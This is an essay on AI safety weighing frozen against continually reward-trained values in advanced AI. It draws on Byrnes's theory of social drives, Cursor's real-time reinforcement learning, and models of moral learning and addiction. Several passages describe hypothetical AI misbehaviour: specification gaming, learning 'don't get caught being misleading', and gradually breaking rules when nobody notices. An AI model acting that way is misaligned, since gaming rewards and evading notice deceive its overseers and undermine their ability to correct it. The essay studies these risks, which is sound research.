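# Frozen values and continually rewarded values, and which are safer in advanced AI

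## First establish what keeps learning, and from what

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. A person, an animal or a program acts, something scores the result, and the score makes the same behaviour more or less likely next time. People learn this way all their lives. Praise, pain, embarrassment and company keep changing what they want, and can make them kinder or crueller. Developers train most publicly used AI models partly on reward, then end the training and release them. Nothing a user later tells such a model changes what it learned in training. Some researchers and companies want models to keep learning from use after release.

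It is an open question in AI safety whether an advanced AI would be safer if it stopped learning or if it kept learning from reward. Under continual reward, a system's values keep changing for as long as it operates, so it can lose good values as well as bad ones. A system that has stopped learning keeps both. Anyone choosing between these arrangements, or judging someone else's choice, needs to know which part of the system learns and where its reward comes from. The usual terms, especially "frozen", make this unclear.

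### Weights, rewards and values

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that these weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. What a model learns about chemistry is stored in the same set of weights as what it learns about honesty.

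A reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. In a brain it is largely inborn. Pain lowers the score, food raises it when one is hungry, and various social drives also affect it. In an AI system, programmers write the reward function or train another model to supply it. It might give a point when software passes its tests, or a higher score to answers that human graders prefer.

A value function is a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. Someone who has eaten well at a restaurant feels drawn to it from across the street. No reward has come yet, so the attraction must come from an estimate learned from earlier meals. "Values" in the everyday sense, such as loyalty or fairness, also include principles, habits and self-image, but the value function is the part that reward changes most directly.

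### Updating a belief and updating a desire

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes the brain as running two learning algorithms continuously throughout life. One learns about the world from the senses and finds plans that suit current desires. The other uses the reward function to update the desires themselves. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's picture of the world but not their desires. A person who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant gains a new desire. The second algorithm can also remove a desire, as when a depressed person finds that something they used to enjoy has become unpleasant and stops wanting it.

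A change in beliefs and a change in values can look the same from outside, because decisions depend on both. A donor may stop giving to a charity after discovering that it is fraudulent, or after ceasing to care about the poor. Similarly, an AI system that behaves differently some months after release may have learned a fact, or it may have come to favour a different outcome. Only the second kind of change bears directly on whether its values have stayed the same.

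Byrnes thinks that a highly capable AI would have to keep learning about the world. He finds it less far-fetched to stop or limit its learning of new desires. Doing so might make the system less capable, depending on how much of its competence comes from foresight, which needs no new desires, and how much from learned habit, which does. He is writing about a type of AI that nobody has built yet, modelled on the brain, in which he expects beliefs and desires to occupy separate but connected structures. Other researchers expect a single learned structure that mixes the two. Present language models have no obvious part that a developer could freeze to stop only the learning of desires. Freezing the weights stops both kinds of learning there, so new facts have to reach the model some other way.

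### One rule that corrects and corrupts

The simplest rule for learning a value from reward fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current estimate of how good a behaviour is, and r is the reward the behaviour has just brought, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference r − V is the error in that estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to V each time. Unlike this one-line rule, temporal-difference learning, the method Byrnes has in mind for desires, also takes account of the estimated value of the next situation, so value spreads backwards from a reward to the events that led up to it.

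Suppose a man has learned to enjoy mocking a colleague and values it at 0.8. He then joins a team where nobody laughs, so every attempt brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each attempt lowers the value by a tenth, so after n attempts it is 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ. It falls to 0.72 after the first attempt, 0.648 after the second, and about 0.47 after the fifth. After ten, it is about 0.28, and continued learning has corrected most of the bad value.

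Another man starts by valuing mockery at 0.2, the value the first man should have had, and joins a team that laughs at it every time. The reward is now 1, and it is misleading. His estimate rises to 0.28, then to 0.352, passes one half at the fifth laugh and reaches about 0.72 after ten. The arithmetic is the same as before, but in the opposite direction, and in both cases the distance from the reward shrinks from 0.8 to 0.28. The second man's change is a small instance of value drift, a change that nobody chose and that the original values would not endorse.

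If α is 0, neither change takes place. The first man still values mockery at 0.8 among people who hate it, and the second still values it at 0.2 no matter what his new friends find funny.

A smaller learning rate does not solve the problem, because it slows the repair as much as the damage. At α = 0.05, ten corrections bring the mistaken value only to 0.48, and ten misleading rewards still take the sound one to 0.52. The mixture of rewards does make a difference. If three in every ten are misleading (r = 1) and the rest are right (r = 0), the estimate eventually hovers around 0.3, wherever it began. Under continual reward, the value therefore depends less on where it started and more on the quality of the rewards as learning goes on. If learning is switched off, the outcome depends entirely on the value at that moment.

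The one-line rule drastically simplifies how brains learn. A person holds many estimates at once, reflects on them, and can discount praise from people whose judgment they don't respect. The rule also doesn't describe how a language model stores values, because no single number inside the network represents honesty. Training on reward adjusts a vast number of weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and an adjustment meant to change one habit can change another. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" conversational personality also made it talk more about goblins. The rule leaves out such side effects, so it probably understates the ways continued training can go wrong.

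Byrnes describes the resulting trade-off between shaping an AI's desires too much and too little as "pick your poison", and he offers no solution. The longer the desire-learning runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function. Any real reward function has flaws, so the system drifts towards specification gaming, which means scoring well in ways its designer never intended. Stopping early limits that pressure but leaves the system with whatever desires it has picked up by then, which may depend on accidents of its training. It also leaves the problem of concept extrapolation, which is applying an idea such as "helpfulness" to situations unlike any it was learned from. Byrnes doesn't think one well-timed stop would be enough, because the system may learn the wrong desire first. For example, "don't get caught being misleading" could be easier to learn than "don't be misleading".

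### The usual life of a language model

In practice, developers always stop training at about the same point. They first train the model on a huge amount of text. Then they commonly tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of its answers become a reward that adjusts the weights further. When they are satisfied with the results, they freeze the model, evaluate it, release it, and later replace it with another.

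Evaluation depends heavily on the freeze. Testers run benchmarks on the release version and try to provoke it into misbehaving, and they often do the same with variants, such as a copy without harmlessness training. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, the settings for the filters and monitors that watch a model after release also come from those tests. All of this assumes that the model the public uses on a given day is the same one the testers saw.

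After release, praise or complaints in a chat don't change a model's weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or job is reading notes from a separate database, much as it might read a web page, according to Transformer. To teach the model something new, the developer has to train it again, usually on the old and new material together. Training on the new material alone tends to overwrite what the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new trainable ones. It works better for small changes than for large ones.

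Developers freeze models largely because further training can make them forget what they learned earlier, so the practice is weak evidence that anyone compared frozen values with continually rewarded ones and preferred the frozen ones. Freezing still protects models. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model racism, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erode its original training.

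### Four levels, and three questions about "frozen"

A model with fixed weights can still carry information from one moment to the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where this happens.

| Level | What changes with experience | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not at all | Each query handled alone |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | An ordinary multi-turn chat |
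| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory feature |
| Parameter-based | The system's own parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions | A model that trains on its own use |

In their formal version, a system has an internal state z, and its answer to an input x is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on both, p(· | z, x). After each turn, an update mechanism changes z based on the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question gives the same distribution of possible answers for every user on every day. One system can combine several levels. Their scheme excludes one-off retraining at a user's request and the release of a new version, because neither is a continuous and automatic adaptation to experience.

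By this standard hardly any popular chatbot is frozen, since nearly all of them take account of earlier turns in a conversation. People more often use the word loosely, calling a model frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use, even if its developer may later replace it with a retrained version. This looser sense is the useful one for asking what happens to a model's values, as long as three matters are kept separate.

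Even models whose weights stay fixed in use can differ in whether the developer can replace them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can swap in a new version overnight. A company that has published its weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, though other people can alter them. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 and 2.5 models on Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5. A frozen model's correctability (how readily someone can find and change a mistaken value) therefore depends on who holds the copies and who is looking for mistakes.

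In most products, a promise that "the model is frozen" does not rule out changes in behaviour, even if the weights stay fixed. A long conversation can lead a model to answer in ways it would have refused at the start, and a memory feature can carry that influence into the next session. Memory can also let reward in. If a system records which replies pleased a user and consults that record next time, feedback shapes its behaviour without changing any weights.

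### Whether anyone has released a model that rewrites itself

Going by public accounts up to November 2026, no frontier developer (one of the few companies building the most capable models) appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. An October 2026 opinion column in Mint describes released models' weights as static and predicts that self-updating models will eventually arrive. In November, Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reported researchers' claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a much smaller model by editing its weights directly, but it discussed a model editing its own weights only as speculation about the future. These are journalists' descriptions of general practice, and a company could be doing more in private than it announces.

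One model seemed to be an exception. In February 2026 xAI promoted a test version of Grok as having a "rapid learning" architecture that would improve continuously in public use. The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) noted that the company had not fully disclosed the internal details. The description would fit either weights that change during use or frequent retraining behind the scenes.

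Cursor has come closer, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, calculates an adjustment to all the weights and runs the adjusted model through a set of tests. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial comparing versions, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.28% more of the model's edits survived in their code.

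Composer's weights therefore change in response to reward from real use, several times a day if all goes well. But this is still a very fast form of gated retraining, where a developer changes a model only in separate batches and tests each before release, so no copy of Composer changes while somebody is working with it. Cursor was a start-up when it published the account. By July 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, had acquired it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so a frontier developer now has the method.

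Elsewhere the work is at an earlier stage or a smaller scale. The Mint column describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment in which language models wrote their own training notes and updated their weights from them. One small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. Google's experimental Titans design keeps the main model fixed but adds a small memory module that changes its weights whenever something surprising happens, so only some of the weights change. A start-up called Trajectory retrains openly available models on feedback from its customers' use, as Inc. Russia reports. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has set up a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents this as their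 goal, with no finished product yet.

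## Judge what continual reward teaches people about right and wrong

The best argument for letting an AI keep learning from reward is that people do, and many become better for it. Toddlers hit each other over toys. Most adults would be ashamed to, after years of making playmates cry, angering their parents, apologizing and making up. An adult who still had a two-year-old's values would be dangerous. But the argument applies to AI only if an AI would learn from something similar, so it matters what the child learned from.

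### How reward can teach someone to care

The philosopher Peter Railton argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that moral feelings draw on a general learning system, even though they often come quickly and without reasons, which makes them look inborn. This system builds up expectations from experience and revises them when they turn out wrong. A nurse may feel uneasy about how a colleague is talking to a patient because she has heard hundreds of such conversations, even if she can't say what is wrong with this one. If Railton is right, her unease is a kind of evidence, and its reliability depends on the experience behind it.

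This kind of learning needs a source of reward, and Steven Byrnes proposes two that he thinks nearly everyone is born with. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes one of them, sympathy reward, which makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend seems to suffer. A girl who grabs her friend's toy enjoys having it but dislikes seeing her friend cry. If the crying bothers her enough, grabbing toys loses its appeal. Just believing that a friend is suffering also feels unpleasant, even if the friend is in another country.

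Sympathy alone would make a poor morality, because it gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink without asking. Byrnes thinks they are usually stopped by approval reward, the subject of his *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). Suppose a man is talking to Zoe, whom he admires. He feels good if she seems pleased with him and bad if she seems annoyed. Later he can get a fainter version of either feeling by imagining what she would think. Byrnes uses this to explain why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. He also thinks it makes people fairly relaxed about changes in their own values, since their friends generally admire someone who grows wiser.

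The psychologists Daniel Sznycer and Leda Cosmides similarly describe pride as an internal reward for acts that lead others to value a person, as Estrada reported for the University of California, Santa Barbara. Cosmides points out that people would do badly if they learned what brings approval only after acting.

Byrnes's theory goes well beyond the evidence. A researcher who had earlier proposed related ideas wrote a sympathetic account of it in the magazine Asterisk, and even he describes the theory as far from validated in its details. He does find some support for it. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes places the inborn reward rules. Another laboratory has identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and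 company attractive. These findings make inborn social rewards plausible in general, but the particular circuit that Byrnes holds responsible for sympathy and approval is still a hypothesis.

### Habits and reasoning about consequences

Reward can teach someone to dislike an action itself or to dislike what the action leads to. Fiery Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) uses this difference to explain much of moral psychology. In model-free learning, a person comes to feel good or bad about an action because of what has followed it in the past. In model-based learning, the person works out what the action would cause this time and judges that.

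*Simulating Murder* (2012), by Cushman and colleagues, had already shown that people can be averse to a violent act even when they don't expect it to do harm. Volunteers carried out pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer or firing a fake gun at the experimenter. They knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels still constricted, a sign of stress. This response was stronger than when they watched someone else perform the same act or made a similar movement with no violent meaning. Judging by consequences alone would have given them no reason for stress, so it came from the act itself, which had become unpleasant.

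An aversion like this is useful when someone has a clever argument for doing harm, because the argument doesn't remove the feeling. It can also outlast its purpose, as when a person feels guilty about breaking a religious rule years after leaving the religion. A lifetime of reward therefore produces some values that are easier to change than others. New information can change a judgment about consequences in a minute, but changing a habit may take many new experiences.

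### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Children's moral learning is little evidence about whether values should stay open in adulthood. That question requires evidence from adults whose attitudes changed for the better and stayed changed. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla looked for such a change among 501 Miami voters in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Fifty-six canvassers went door to door. In conversations of about ten minutes, they encouraged some voters to see things from a transgender person's point of view, partly by having them recall a time when other people had judged them for being different. They talked with the other voters about recycling.

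In later surveys, the voters from the first group showed less prejudice than those who had talked about recycling. The difference lasted at least three months and was larger than the average improvement in Americans' feelings towards gay people between 1998 and 2012.

Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the first, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect. When the canvasser and the voter also exchanged personal stories, and the canvasser listened without judging, attitudes improved for at least four months. But the improvement was only 0.08 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

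These experiments are good evidence that adults' social attitudes can still change, and that telling a story to a patient listener can change them when an argument can't. They are weaker evidence about reward, because nobody measured it. The voters may have felt sympathy, enjoyed the canvasser's acceptance, or simply remembered something relevant. The canvassers also decided beforehand how they wanted attitudes to change. Someone with the opposite aim could try a similar conversation, and nothing in the experiments suggests that adults' values become kinder on their own.

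### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a boy from a slave-owning town who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As they get closer to the free states, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He believes he is helping to steal from Miss Watson, Jim's owner, who has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to betray his friend, so he says the man is white.

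The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses this scene in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck believes that people can own other people and that helping a slave escape is theft. He has no argument against these beliefs, only his feeling for Jim, and he acts on that feeling. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who in Bennett's reading felt some sympathy for his victims and took pride in overcoming it for the sake of his principles.

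Sympathy leads Huck to save Jim, but Huck never corrects his principles and still believes in slavery. He thinks he has done wrong, notices that he would have felt just as bad if he had handed Jim over, and decides not to bother with morality any more. Bennett wants people to check their principles against their sympathies and to stay willing to revise the principles. He doesn't conclude that sympathy should always win, since it can mislead people too.

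Byrnes's two rewards fit the story well. Huck's conscience came from years of approval and disapproval in a slave-owning town, and his sympathy came from days and nights on a raft with Jim. Continual reward produced both but gave him no way to tell which was right. Because the story is fiction, it can show only that such a conflict makes sense, not how often sympathy wins.

### Caring about people who are not there

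Jim was sitting next to Huck on the raft, but many of the people affected by someone's choices are elsewhere, and reward learning is likely to be bad at protecting them. If a woman cheats an absent friend and nothing unpleasant follows, she would probably learn that cheating absent friends is fine. After enough experiences like that, she would care only about people in the same room.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why this doesn't usually happen. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will irritate the eye of an alien too distant for anyone on Earth ever to meet, and 100,000 people will be spared HIV. Nobody will ever know. He presses it, and Omega comes back each day with a worse bargain. By the tenth day, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy, peaceful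 aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses.

Byrnes compares himself with an AI in training whose reward depends only on what its trainers can observe. The AI breaks a small rule, nobody notices, and it benefits. It then tries something slightly worse. Since it keeps being rewarded for breaking rules unnoticed, it learns to do so in general. Byrnes would get away with his crime just as easily, but unlike the AI, he finds it unpleasant to think about the aliens' suffering, and that feeling is as real and immediate as stubbing a toe.

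Byrnes suggests a reason the unpleasant feeling doesn't fade. In his account, the brain recognises other people by a few inborn cues, such as faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. From experiences with those cues it learns a broader detector, which also responds to the mere thought of someone. The aliens have no faces and talk by gurgling, so they would never trigger the inborn cues. If the detector kept learning while he thought about them, it would soon stop responding. Byrnes proposes that it learns only when a real person triggers the inborn cues. At other times its learning rate, the α of the update rule, is zero, but it still responds, so the compassion people learn around others wouldn't fade when they are alone.

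Brains can switch learning on and off in this way, at least in birds. A young songbird learns by practising an older bird's song thousands of times. According to Asterisk, when it sings alone, dopamine neurons signal how close each note came to the original. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stays as it is. The resemblance to Byrnes's theory is only partial, because in his theory company starts the learning instead of stopping it.

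Byrnes has since written, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), that he had linked the pause too closely with kindness. Pausing updates can preserve a concern for others once something else has created it, but by itself it produces things like phobias and caution. He refuses the button because his reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

Not everyone would refuse, either. A reader replied to the original article that at least 1 to 5% of people would probably keep pressing. The reader also thought that most decent behaviour depends on needing other people and on the risk of punishment, and gave the colonisation of Africa as a case where neither held anyone back. Byrnes replied that he thought he agreed with all of it. He uses human kindness to show that such a motive is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is.

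### Why slave owners did not learn better

Slavery is a hard case for anyone who trusts continual reward. Slave owners saw enslaved people suffer every day, often for a lifetime. If people learn sympathy by being around others, slave owners had every opportunity to learn it, yet slavery lasted for thousands of years.

*Social drives 1* has a good explanation. Seeing another person suffer is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to end the unpleasantness. A slave owner could also avoid thinking about the people in his fields, look at them as he looked at tools or livestock, regard them as enemies, decide they didn't matter, or tell himself they were contented. Each of these brings relief, which is a reward, so he could learn from sympathy itself to stop noticing their suffering. Hostility makes this easier, since hostile emotions can promote the dehumanisation of other groups (Giner-Sorolla,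 Martínez and colleagues, *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*). An owner who feared a revolt would have had more reason to be hostile. Wanting approval didn't correct this either, because most of the people whose good opinion he wanted owned slaves too.

In the comments on Byrnes's article, another reader argued that culture and reasoning deserve more credit than inborn social instincts for changing people's minds. Widespread opposition to slavery among free people did come late, though the reader overstated this by writing that almost nobody objected before the eighteenth century, even while living with slaves. The slaves objected, and Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slave-owning in the fourth century. In the reader's view, people used argument to extend the crude sympathy they were born with, and the conclusions spread through books and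 conversation until some people felt them as strongly as any instinct. The reader's main example is utilitarianism, which asks people to count everyone's welfare equally. Hardly anyone had such an intuition before philosophers argued for it.

Byrnes replied that culture depends on reward as well. People absorb it selectively, copying the habits and preferences of those they admire because inborn drives make this rewarding. Moral arguments also have to appeal to some feeling. A movement to help distant strangers can draw on compassion, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no feeling supports that cause. He added that xenophobia also draws on real human drives, and that the values people end up with may be underdetermined.

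That last admission weakens the case for continual reward. If the same drives can support both abolition and xenophobia, they explain why people care about moral questions but not which answers they reach. It also took argument, example and political struggle to turn people against slavery. Its decline took generations, and some of the people who rejected it had never accepted it. Replacing one generation with another that was brought up differently is closer to releasing a new version of a model than to updating an old one.

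If much of morality lies in what people have written and argued, as the reader believes, a model could learn it from text and then stop learning. It could still reason about new cases within a conversation, without further reward. The reader even preferred the morality of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, to that of a randomly chosen human as a basis for ruling the world.

### Values that stay stuck

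A person who is terrified of spiders may stay terrified after fifty years of meeting harmless ones, even though her brain keeps learning from reward all that time.

Byrnes, drawing on a 2021 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains this as a loop. One part of the brain learns to predict when the body is about to become alarmed, and its prediction can itself set off the alarm. When someone with a spider phobia sees a garden spider, this part of the brain predicts alarm, and their heart races, which makes the prediction come true. The brain gets no separate signal that the spider was harmless. The loop may persist through thousands of these encounters, and breaking it can take carefully designed exposure therapy, in which a therapist brings the patient into contact with the feared thing under controlled conditions.

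Avoidance can have a similar effect. Someone who leaves the room whenever a spider appears never finds out what would have happened if she had stayed, so she keeps her mistaken fear. Avoidance can also protect a good preference, as when Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.

A mind that never stops learning can therefore have values that are frozen in practice. The process that Byrnes thinks preserves compassion for absent people resembles the one that keeps a phobia going, because in both cases a learned reaction continues without the evidence that would revise it. Lifelong reward makes correction possible, but someone else may still have to notice the mistake and arrange the experience that would correct it.

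### Whether an AI would have the same signal

When someone defends a continually learning AI by comparing it to a person who improved, an assessor should ask what signal corrected the person and whether the AI would have it. Huck Finn changed course because betraying Jim felt unbearable. A programming model that learns from whether users keep its edits gets no equivalent signal. If a user is happy with an edit that subtly makes their product harmful to strangers, the model gets the same reward as for good work. Learning more from that signal can make the model a better programmer without teaching it anything about harm to strangers.

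Researchers disagree about whether concern for others would arise anyway. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural by-product of learning from reward. He argued that a brain that has learned to find its own pain bad will react similarly to someone else's, because the two situations resemble each other. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that have something in common, such as tofu and feta. On Millidge's view, an AI might pick up some empathy from ordinary rewards, but if Byrnes is right, its designers have to supply a reward that produces it.

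The answer also depends on how developers build the system. Language models learn from the writing of people who care about approval, and Byrnes observes that they behave to some extent as if they cared about it too. Pessimists consider this behaviour fake or brittle. If an agent gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, Byrnes expects it to have no approval reward unless programmers write one, which nobody yet knows how to do. Secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules wouldn't be enough, because in his view the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules.

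Byrnes told the reader who had praised Claude's morality that today's language models are basically fine, and he thinks this is mainly because they imitate people. He expects reinforcement learning to influence future models more, and imitation to matter relatively less. If he is right, continual reward could wear away the decent values that a language model picked up from human writing, unless the reward favoured them.

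Even a faithful copy of the human signals might fail in a system far more powerful than the people around it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers both sides of this question. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI capable of making plans in which discovery was practically impossible might never imagine being caught. But Byrnes also dislikes lying to people who wouldn't much mind, and he will annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he is mostly protecting his idea of himself as an honest person. He thinks such a motive could survive a great difference in power, but only in a system built in a particular way, which he has so far only sketched.

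## Recognise how continual reward corrupts people

Learning from reward can make people worse as well as better. A drug can distort the reward signal they learn from. Small changes, each acceptable when it happens, can add up to a large change they would have refused. People also choose much of what rewards them, including who they spend time with, so they can steer their own values without noticing. These kinds of corruption work differently and show different signs, so a safeguard against one may do little to prevent another.

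### A reward error that learning cannot cancel

Under the rule for learning a value, V ← V + α(r − V), the estimate V stops changing once it equals the reward r, because the error, r − V, is then zero. Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger, carry this error signal in the brain. A monkey's dopamine cells fire when it gets an unexpected sip of juice. After a light has come before the juice many times, the cells fire at the light and not at the juice, which the monkey now expects.

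Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), worked out what would happen if the brain treated this extra dopamine as a reward error. Leaving out his time delays, the rule becomes:

V ← V + α · max(r − V + D, D)

D is the dopamine that the drug adds. The rule takes the larger of the two terms, so the error never falls below D, however high V has risen. An ordinary reward has no D, and the original rule applies.

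Redish simulated a drug with r = 1 and D = 0.025. The table compares this drug with an ordinary reward that also has r = 1. Both values in the table start at zero, and the learning rate α is 0.1.

| Number of experiences | Learned value of the ordinary reward | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

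After ten experiences of each, the learned values of the two are hard to tell apart. The ordinary reward's value then levels off at 1, which is what it is worth. The drug's value passes 1 at the 36th dose and rises by 0.0025 with every dose after that, so each further dose makes the estimate less accurate, whereas learning normally makes it more accurate. If the user has also learned to value something twice as good, with an r of 2, the drug's value passes that too at about the 436th dose.

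In Redish's simulations, raising the price of the drug reduced its use, but by less than a similar rise reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. An observer could look for this gap, which should widen the longer someone uses the drug. A reward for staying off the drug should therefore work best early on. Some treatment programmes use vouchers as the reward, and Redish thought his model might explain why vouchers help only partly.

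He didn't believe that the drug's value really grows for ever, since the body adjusts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, all the values stayed finite and the simulations otherwise behaved much as before.

### The test that went against the model

Blocking, a well-known effect in animal learning, posed a more serious problem for Redish. Once a rat has learned that a tone signals food, it learns little about a light that later appears with the tone. The rat already expects the food, so there is no prediction error left to learn from. Redish saw that if cocaine always produces an error, a rat given cocaine instead of food should learn about the light as well.

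Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this with rats in 2007. They taught the rats to associate one signal with cocaine, then added a second signal alongside it. The second signal had less effect on these rats than on rats that had never learned the first. Blocking had therefore occurred with cocaine, the drug Redish had built the model around.

Nicotine gave the opposite result. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders* tested 134 rats with either food or nicotine and measured how much they would press a lever for the second signal. With food, a blocked signal drew 59% of presses and an unblocked one 69%, a significant difference. With nicotine, the difference was not significant, as Redish had predicted. The drugs may work differently, or the result may depend on details of the experiments.

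*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that rats offered a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin tended to choose the saccharin, even though cocaine raises dopamine far more. On Redish's account, repeated doses should have raised cocaine's value, though he never claimed that a drug beats every alternative. The rats came to prefer saccharin even as they grew more sensitive to cocaine's stimulant effects.

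Later modellers kept the idea of a corrupted learning signal but changed how it works. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long-term use, so ordinary pleasures fall short of it. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* separates a person's considered view of the drug from lower-level preferences for the actions that lead to it. In that model, punishment can deter a new user but not a long-term one, and blocking can occur. Redish moved towards a broader view. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), he and two colleagues proposed that addiction is a failure of the decision-making system, which can break down in more than one place.

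Gambling is a further difficulty because it can become addictive, and *Disordered gambling* points out that the original model implies only drugs can. The same review calls the human tests of the model equivocal. The exact rule in the table is therefore probably wrong, at least for cocaine. It still shows how a learner can go wrong through practice when something other than the outcome drives the error signal.

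### Wanting something more without liking it more

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) defends a rival account that Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993. In their view, dopamine makes people want things but has little to do with how much they enjoy them. They came to this view through experiments on rats. After researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in certain brain areas, the rats never ate or drank of their own accord. But when someone put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as much as before.

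Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to anything associated with the drug, such as a pipe, a street corner or a vivid memory. They call this sensitization. It can last for years after someone stops using the drug, which would explain relapses long after withdrawal has ended. The person's enjoyment of the drug need not change. In one ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

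The separation can be surprisingly large. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and insisted that they had pressed the two buttons about equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of a rat's brain each time it came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggests that they had come to enjoy the shocks.

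The two theories are closer than they first appear, since Redish says that his value function resembles wanting more than liking. But in his model the user has learned too high a value for the drug, whereas in Robinson and Berridge's theory a user can know that the drug is no longer worth it and still feel a powerful urge on seeing a needle. The urge therefore depends heavily on the surroundings. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, often report no craving during a long flight, when they can't smoke, but start craving a cigarette shortly before landing. Someone who assessed them mid-flight could easily conclude that they had lost interest in smoking.

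People also take drugs to relieve withdrawal or distress, to fit in, or out of habit, and Robinson and Berridge accept that these reasons may be enough to explain why many users take them. They cite an estimate that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, so exposure to a powerful reward does not corrupt everyone. They think the most telling sign of addiction is desire that grows out of proportion to enjoyment, often in someone who sincerely wants to stop.

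### What happened to patients on dopamine drugs

Most people who develop an addiction chose to take the drug, so their earlier character may partly explain both the choice and the addiction. Patients with Parkinson's disease offer a better test of what a drug itself does, because they take medication to help them move. The disease destroys dopamine-producing cells and makes movement difficult, so many patients take dopamine agonists, which act directly on the brain's dopamine receptors. These drugs also reach the circuits involved in motivation, and some patients start gambling, shopping, overeating or pursuing sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse-control disorders.

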